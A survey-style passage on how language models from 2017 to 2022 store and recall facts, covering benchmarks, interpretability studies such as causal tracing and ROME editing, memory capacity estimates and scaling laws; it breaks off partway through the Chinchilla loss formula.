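# Factual recall and long-range coherence in large language models, 2017 to 2022

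## Language models in 2017 and how recall and coherence are tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It can write by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Engineers had used such models for decades in speech recognisers and translation systems. Between 2018 and 2022, the best-known models grew from about a hundred million adjustable numbers to hundreds of billions. They also began to answer factual questions without consulting a source and to write a page or more without losing the subject. Most of their training was meant only to improve text prediction, not to develop either ability. This growth therefore raises the question of whether alignment kept up with what the models could do. Alignment is the work of making a model reliably do what its developers and users intend, including telling the truth.

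Researchers don't agree on when a language model counts as "large". Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, suggest a threshold of one billion tokens of training data rather than a threshold based on model size. They also require that the model can generate text and that people can reuse what it has learned for other tasks. Their definition includes the whole GPT series, BERT, and even some simple word-count models that predate neural networks.

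### Predicting the next token

Text enters a model as a sequence of tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word: in an example from Chang and Bergen's *Language Model Behavior* (2023), "preposterous" becomes the three tokens "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, and at each position in a text it computes a probability for every one of them. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from this standard formula, which for a text of n tokens s₁ to sₙ comes to

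p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given".

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They start at arbitrary values. The developers run a stretch of real text through the model, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. They repeat this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. This stage is called pre-training, and a model with no further training is called a base model.

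Some models learn to fill gaps instead. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each training sequence at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to restore the originals from the words on both sides. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, removed whole spans and trained their model, T5, to write out the missing text. Knowing facts helps a model do either task. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) shows a training sentence about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 with several pieces removed. A model that has stored information about Roosevelt in its parameters will restore those pieces better than one that has only learned grammar.

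Developers have two main ways to get a base model to do a particular task. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on examples of the task, usually thousands or more, which changes its parameters. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, for instance, can teach T5 to answer "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" with the date from its pre-training data. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt (the text the model is to continue), followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. A test is called zero-shot if the prompt contains an instruction but no examples.

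### The Transformer

Nearly every model in this history is a Transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The original translation model had six layers in each half, and GPT-3 had 96. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other positions in the text into each position, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into probabilities over the vocabulary. In the layers that generate text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.

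The standard design until then was the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a single internal state after each. Because each state depends on the one before, a computer cannot process the positions of a training text in parallel. The network also has to carry information from the start of a passage through every later update, and Vaswani and colleagues argue that such long paths make distant connections harder to learn. In a Transformer, one attention step links any two positions directly, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. This is one reason why each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

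### Perplexity

The usual measure of a model's predictions is perplexity, the exponential of the mean negative log probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their mean is 1.386, and the exponential of that mean, the perplexity, is 4. On average, the model did as well as one that chose evenly among four options at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

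Perplexities are comparable only if they average over the same unit, and some researchers count per word while others count per token. The averaging itself is a bigger limitation here, because most tokens in ordinary prose can be predicted from the few words before them. A model can therefore improve its perplexity a good deal through better grammar and idiom while still getting names and dates wrong. The choice of text also matters. The One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard test of the time, consists of sentences in shuffled order. Radford and colleagues point out that shuffling removes all long-range structure, so scores on the benchmark cannot show whether a model keeps to a subject. Devlin and colleagues avoided training on that kind of corpus because it lacks this structure.

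### The situation in 2017

In 2017, systems that answered factual questions normally combined a search engine with a model that extracted the answer from the results. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes one such system, DrQA. For each question, DrQA compared word and word-pair counts across about five million Wikipedia articles and retrieved five of them. A recurrent network then processed their paragraphs and selected the span of text most likely to be the answer. DrQA relied on Wikipedia for its facts and could only answer by copying a span from an article, so it depended on the search to find the right one.

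A few researchers had tried to do without the documents. In 2015, Vinyals and Le presented a conversational network that stored all its information in its parameters. According to Radford and colleagues, Vinyals and Le could report only qualitative results because no good test set existed.

The same network's output shows what was wrong with generated text. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, quote an exchange in which it answers that its job is lawyer and then, when asked what it does, that it is a doctor. Each reply suits its question but contradicts the other. A system that could contradict itself about a fact from one short answer to the next was far from able to keep a long story consistent. One exchange is thin evidence about a whole class of systems, but the same researchers also tried several language models, some with added memory, on their new test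 of wider context, and none came near human performance.

### What the two abilities are

Factual recall means producing a correct fact from the model's parameters alone, without looking anything up. It is easily confused with reading comprehension, in which the model receives a passage containing the answer and has to find it. For example, given an encyclopedia paragraph stating that the Ottoman Empire had 32 provinces at the beginning of the 17th century, a model can give the number without having learned anything about the Ottomans. Roberts and colleagues compare a system that searches a document collection to a student taking an open-book exam. In their own test, which they call closed-book question answering, the model receives only the question.

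A text has long-range coherence when its topic, people, things, events and argument stay consistent across many sentences or pages. Coherence is separate from fluency within the sentence, since every sentence can read well even if the text calls the same person a lawyer at first and a doctor later. It is also separate from truth, since a novel can be coherent throughout and describe only invented events.

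### Tests of recall

Researchers studying closed-book answering repeatedly use three sets of questions that predate this work. They adapted the sets by removing the documents or database entries that came with the questions.

- **TriviaQA.** Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected about 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only afterwards looked for documents that might support the answers. One item asks which 1961 commando film took its inspiration from the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*).
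- **Natural Questions.** Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine, more than 300,000 in all. An annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five results and marked the answer if the page had one. A typical item asks who took the first steps on the moon in 1969 (Neil Armstrong).
- **WebQuestions.** This smaller set, of about 5,800 questions, comes from Berant, Chou and colleagues' *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (2013). They gathered questions through Google's query suggestions and paid online workers to answer them from Freebase, a public database of facts. One item asks what part of the atom Chadwick discovered (the neutron).

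A model can do well on one question set and poorly on another because the questions differ in how they are worded and what knowledge they require. Trivia questions tend to contain several clues, and one is often enough to find the answer. Joshi and colleagues cite a question about the man who led the Mormons from 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City. Anyone who knows that Brigham Young founded the city can ignore the other clues. The search queries in Natural Questions are shorter and less carefully worded, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the set tends to test very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia.

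Scoring is mostly by exact match. A program puts the model's answer and the listed answers into lower case, strips out articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives credit only if the results are identical. This is easy and objective, but it penalizes models that word their own answers. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers from T5 that the program had marked wrong on Natural Questions. In 20 cases the answer was right but in different words, and in another 20 it was right but missing from the list. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, the model named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the list had only "Florida". The answers to a further 17 questions depended on the date or on an article the model did not have. That leaves 93 real errors, so exact-match scores from this period probably understate recall by a fair margin.

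### A test of distant context

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, a man with a cigarette steps back and holds up his hands. Julia reassures him that she has already focused on her friend and that he only needs to click the shutter. In the final sentence, he throws the cigarette away and takes the camera. The word "camera" does not appear earlier in the passage, and it would be hard to guess from the final sentence alone.

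Paperno and colleagues built the whole set to have this property. They began with passages from unpublished novels, so that general knowledge would be of little help, and dropped any whose last word a simple language model gave a fairly high probability. Two people in succession then had to guess the word from the full passage. Up to ten others got three guesses each from the final sentence alone, and if any of them guessed the word, they dropped the passage. About one passage in 25 remained, 10,022 in total.

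A right answer on LAMBADA is good evidence that a model has used the earlier sentences, but how it used them is less clear. In more than 80% of the passages the missing word has already appeared, and nearly half of the missing words are proper names, so a model may answer many passages correctly by picking the right name to repeat. The passages also average only about 75 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and the test doesn't require a model to stay consistent with text it has generated, so a high score doesn't show that a model could keep a story coherent for three pages.

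An ordinary language model receives no indication that exactly one word must follow, so it spreads its probability over longer continuations that would also make sense. Brown and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with a few solved examples in front. Results from different papers may therefore reflect different versions of the task.

### The models

The table lists the models that matter most for the years to 2022.

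| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters | Training text | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million | corpus of 800 million words | 512 |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 110 and 340 million | corpus of 3.3 billion words | 512 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of text; token count not published | 1,024 |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | up to 11 billion | about 1 trillion tokens | 512 in pre-training |
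| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 2,048 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | 2,048 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2,048 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | 2,048 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI | not published | not published | not published |

The training column mixes corpus sizes and token totals because the developers used both. A corpus size counts each text once, while a token total counts every pass. BERT went through its corpus many times. Devlin and colleagues report a million steps with a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, which would make about 131 billion tokens, but they ran 90% of the steps on sequences of 128 tokens. If the number of sequences per batch stayed the same, the true total was nearer 43 billion. GPT-3's 300 billion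 tokens include about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, but less than half of the filtered web text available to Brown and colleagues.

GPT and BERT were both trained on BooksCorpus, the collection of novels from which Paperno and colleagues drew the LAMBADA passages. A LAMBADA score for either model could therefore partly reflect text in its training data.

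## How a model stores a fact and brings it back

A trained model consists only of its parameters, so any fact it can produce unaided must be stored somewhere in them. Researchers have looked for such facts by testing which sentences a model can complete, and by altering its internal computations and measuring how the answer changes.

### Facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested which facts BERT and similar models held before any fine-tuning. Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), breaks each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For each relation they wrote one template sentence, filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank and scored a point if the right one came first. Every answer had to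 be a single token, which ruled out many names and titles.

The facts came from four sources. Google-RE covers dates of birth and places of birth and death. T-REx covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database, and ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". For the fourth source, the researchers rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as statements. The scores below are the percentage of facts for which the model ranked the right token first.

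| Source of facts | Number of facts | Always giving the relation's commonest answer | Conventional system | BERT (340 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | not tested | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | not tested | 37.5 | 17.4 |

For Google-RE and T-REx, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a conventional program that extracts facts from text. They gave the program sentences that stated the required facts and generous help with matching names, but BERT still did about as well from its parameters alone. For SQuAD, they compared BERT with DrQA, which could search Wikipedia and did about twice as well.

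A model might fail on one prompt template and succeed on another that means the same. Petroni and colleagues accept that their result depends on wording, and argue that LAMA therefore gives a lower bound on the facts a model stores. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports them, reporting that more varied prompts raise BERT's scores significantly.

But some of the score is guesswork, so it can also overstate recall. Always giving the most common answer earns 22.0% on T-REx. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that when the easy-to-answer items are left out of LAMA, the smaller BERT model falls from 32.5% to 23.3% on T-REx and from 11.4% to 5.7% on Google-RE. The overall score is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on recall. The best evidence of real recall comes from one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, where always giving the most common answer scored 1.8% and BERT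 scored 74.5%.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

In a Transformer, each attention step and each feed-forward step adds its output to the vector for a token, so the vector works as a running total. The feed-forward steps contain about two-thirds of the parameters, which makes them a natural place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the step as

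FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector for one token, K and V are matrices of parameters, and f is a simple function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key. Multiplying x by a key gives a number that is large when x fits the pattern that the key has come to detect during training. Each key has a partner in V, its value, and the output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its key's number. The layer resembles a lookup table in which many entries match a little at the same time.

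To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to text about television shows, whatever the final word. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in upper layers mostly responded to topic.

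The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the one that had followed the key's strongest example. The tokens almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is thousands of times better than chance, though most values still had no obvious meaning.

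A single entry does not usually determine the layer's output, either. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value. The experiment also examined general patterns in text rather than facts about particular people or places, so it makes the memory interpretation plausible without showing that a given fact is stored in a specific place. That interpretation was still in use in 2025, when *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* started from the same equation and gave knowledge retrieval as one way to interpret it.

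### From the subject to the answer

In a later study, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed individual facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They blocked attention between chosen positions over several neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

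The process starts at the last token of the subject, here "Music", which is the first position where the model can take in the whole name. In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward steps add information about the subject to the vector at this position. The researchers converted the vector into a ranking of tokens and compared the top 50 with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers, nearly half of these tokens appeared in those paragraphs. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off the early feed-forward steps in GPT-2 reduced the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

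Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Music" cannot depend on "is owned by", which comes later. The model therefore assembles a broad set of associations with Beats Music before it processes the words that specify which one is needed.

Information about the relation then moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. In somewhat higher layers, attention from the last position to the enriched subject vector extracts the attribute, "Apple". Blocking this attention cut the probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top token in the output of at least one attention step was already the final answer. That token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy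 the vector's top-ranked token.

Some of the facts seem to be stored in the attention parameters. An attention step consists of several parallel units called heads. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters linked the subject to that answer. However, they examined only successful recall, and nearly a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention. Reading intermediate vectors as lists of tokens is an approximation, and it is less accurate in the early layers. The three steps describe one common way the model reaches an answer, and there are probably others.

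### Tracing and editing a fact

Blocking attention shows which connections a prediction needs. An earlier method, causal tracing, shows which intermediate results are enough to restore a prediction after it has failed. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 three times on each prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every intermediate vector.
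2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the input, which usually destroys the prediction.
3. In the last run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector at one position and layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector contributes.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store the facts, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

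They tested the proposal by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they average the layer's internal activity over short random texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives the key k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about what it otherwise predicts for the Space Needle. The new matrix is

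Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C describes how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is the scaled difference between v\* and the value W returned before the edit. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for the new key and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible.

To evaluate ROME, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and similar subjects. On 7,500 of these, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one for nearly every edited statement and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false facts just as reliably, but the true answer was then more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects.

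The edits also carried over into longer text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still called Robert Millikan, another physicist, an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

Meng and colleagues took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they compared the tracing result at each of several layers with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact.

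Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits in the early and middle layers worked even for facts that tracing located in other layers. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy subject. Even in the last of these tests, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

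Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running total. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to store it. Causal tracing still shows where information about the answer is present during a computation, and it correctly identified the last token of the subject as important. But a successful edit shows only that changing a layer can control the output, which is weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

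### How many facts fit

It is easier to measure how many facts a model can store than where the facts are stored, if researchers control what the model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random.

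Because the data is random, the information in it can be counted exactly. Choosing one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and choosing one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits. One person's attributes total 47.6 bits, and the place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. With ten million people, each name adds about 4 bits, which brings the total for the dataset to roughly 516 million bits.

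Allen-Zhu and Li trained slightly modernised GPT-2 models on such biographies. They estimated how much information each model had stored by using the probabilities it gave to the names and attributes, ignoring the wording around them. Models from 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After fine-tuning, the models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorise the text word for word.

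Attention layers can evidently store facts too, if training repeats each fact often enough. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models without any feed-forward layers stored almost as much as models with them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 could hold

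175 billion × 2 bits = 350 billion bits ≈ 44 gigabytes

of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. On paper, GPT-3 has room for that 25 times over.

The 44 gigabytes is an upper limit, and a real model will store far less. Storing 2 bits per parameter requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times, in text that contains little else. At 100 appearances, the rate drops to about 1 bit, which would leave 22 gigabytes. When each useful fact appeared 100 times but the text also contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by another factor of 20, which would leave GPT-3 only about 1 gigabyte. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2, so a model can learn to favour good sources if it can recognise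 them. GPT-3's training text was mostly filtered web pages, and many facts in it must have appeared far fewer than 1,000 times. The calculation also extrapolates from models of at most half a billion parameters to one 350 times larger.

Later estimates of the constant vary with what researchers count. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter when GPT-style models memorised uniformly random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this figure with Allen-Zhu and Li's to give a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for small Transformers that memorised random labels. The studies agree more closely that, within one set-up, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

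### Stored but not recalled

A model may store a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it when asked. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, separated storing a fact from producing it, using BART, a Transformer that learns by restoring damaged text. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, BART scored between 23% and 30% on the three usual closed-book test sets but only 1.5% on questions from SQuAD. Scores on the usual sets overstate its ability. On WebQuestions, 604 of its 609 correct answers had also been answers in the fine-tuning data.

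Wang and colleagues then trained BART further on the Wikipedia passages behind the SQuAD questions. To check what it had memorised, they hid the answers in those passages and had it fill them in. It restored 87.3% of the hidden answers with 20 passages, 66.3% with 547, and only 3.9% with 6,020. This decline is far too steep to be explained by the strict scoring, which also required the words after each answer to be right.

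The results were more telling on the smaller sets of passages, where BART had memorised most of the answers. The researchers fine-tuned it on some questions about the passages and tested it on others. It got most of the test questions wrong, although it could fill in most of the same facts when they were blanked out of their original sentences. Fine-tuning on questions also damaged some of what it had memorised.

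Allen-Zhu and Li's work offers a plausible explanation. They note that a model trained on a single wording of each fact can memorise the text and yet be almost unable to use the fact for anything else. BART was trained on one wording of each passage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models that could answer questions were mostly trained on many versions of each biography.

If recall depends on wording, recreating something like the original text before answering should help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* by having a model write out a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. They compare this to a student working out the tenth decimal of pi. The student has probably never read a sentence stating that digit, but can recite 3.1415926535 and count to the 5 at the end. The model gets a prompt with a few example questions and suitable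 passages, but no outside documents to consult.

On Natural Questions, with five examples in the prompt, recitation raised the exact-match score of a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 25.8% to 28.7%. The score of OpenAI's Codex rose from 31.5% to 35.8%, and two smaller models gained 3 to 4 points. Part of the improvement may come from repeated sampling rather than recitation, because Sun and colleagues sampled 20 passages for each question and took the most common answer, whereas the ordinary method used a single attempt.

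Their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more facts, allow a fairer comparison. They also tested chain-of-thought prompting on these questions, with the same 20 attempts and a vote. In this method, the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. PaLM scored 20.5% with a direct answer, 23.7% with reasoning steps and 26.5% with recitation. In the two smaller models, recitation's advantage over reasoning steps was only about 1 point. Recitation seems to bring out facts that a model misses when it answers directly, but the effect is modest.

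Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model that has learned "A is B" in training often cannot answer a question whose answer is A, a problem Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. For example, a model may correctly state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their editing experiments. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change the reversed sentence, and altering both took two separate edits.

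The steps that Geva and colleagues traced suggest why a model may recall an object from its subject but not the subject from its object. The model builds up information about the subject at the subject's position, then extracts the object. This process doesn't require a link from the object back to the subject. On this account, the reverse link may be missing, or it may exist in a form that an open question doesn't retrieve.

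### The WikiProfile study

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts that current models lack from facts they store but fail to recall. Developers do not release the parameters of most of these models, so the researchers relied entirely on the models' answers. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma series and collected eight answers to every question, with and without thinking, which is intermediate text the model writes before it answers. Another model graded the more than 4 million answers.

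The study rests on two definitions. A question counts as passed if more than half of the gradable answers to it are correct.

- A fact is **encoded** if the model passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. In one task it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed at the end. Thinking is off, to keep the model from working the answer out.
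- A fact is **known** if the model passes all four of a set of questions without that text. Two run in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse, each in two wordings.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In the Gemma 3 series, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts not encoded from 85% to 23%. Recall improved more slowly than storage over that range, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

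These definitions make some gap almost inevitable. A fact needs only one success out of two, with about a hundred words of helpful context, to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. If a model passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, independently, only 75% of the facts would count as known. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Among facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when the questions ran in the original direction, so it missed about one in six even on the easier half of the test. Wording, the old objection to LAMA, had no significant effect when Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests.

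GPT-5's recall still fell to 74% on reversed questions. When the researchers offered a choice of four answers, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could pick out answers that they could not produce, which is good evidence that the link often exists in both directions and that the reversal curse in these models is largely a failure of recall. It does not show that the same is true of the smaller models of 2022, which may also have lacked many of the links.

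Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, at least in models trained to think. It recovered 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest, on reversed questions and rare facts. In GPT-5, thinking reduced the difference between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the text a model writes while thinking mainly helps it retrieve what it has already stored, much as a recited passage did for PaLM. Each question concerns a single fact, so there is little for a model to deduce. Models trained to think also became more consistent in their correct answers, which suggests that thinking does not work by producing a wider range of guesses. Thinking requires extra computation for every question, including those the model could have answered at once.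 The study drew its facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in training, so the near-complete storage it found may not extend to facts from more obscure texts.

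## How closed-book scores rose with size and training data

Models recalled far more facts in 2022 than in 2019. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of Natural Questions in 2019 without looking anything up, and PaLM correctly answered 81.4% of TriviaQA in 2022. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the gain because they come from different tests. Chinchilla, for example, scored 72.3% on TriviaQA but only 35.5% on Natural Questions. Most of the progress came from training larger models on more text, and from 2020 developers had formulas to estimate the gains from increasing either one.

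### Scaling laws

The formulas predict a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is again better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss follows a power law: multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For models with as much text as they need, the law is

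L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and positions. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A similar law, with an exponent of 0.095, relates loss to the amount of text. The shape of the model mattered much less. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrow layers.

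Developers usually have a fixed budget of compute, the number of arithmetic operations they can afford. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore needs roughly

C = 6 × N × D

operations, and a larger model has to make do with less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

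Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss for each budget. All three methods indicated that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. By their estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

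Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it during a run on a schedule fixed in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through it, when the steps were still large and the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they could have been, which Hoffmann and colleagues say contributed to the advice to favour size. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and the trend bends at larger scales.

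Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly with a budget of 10²¹ operations. They trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size under the older rule, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the best size under their own. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

### The loss formula applied to Gopher and Chinchilla

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to the final losses of all their models:

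L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 set the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 set the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

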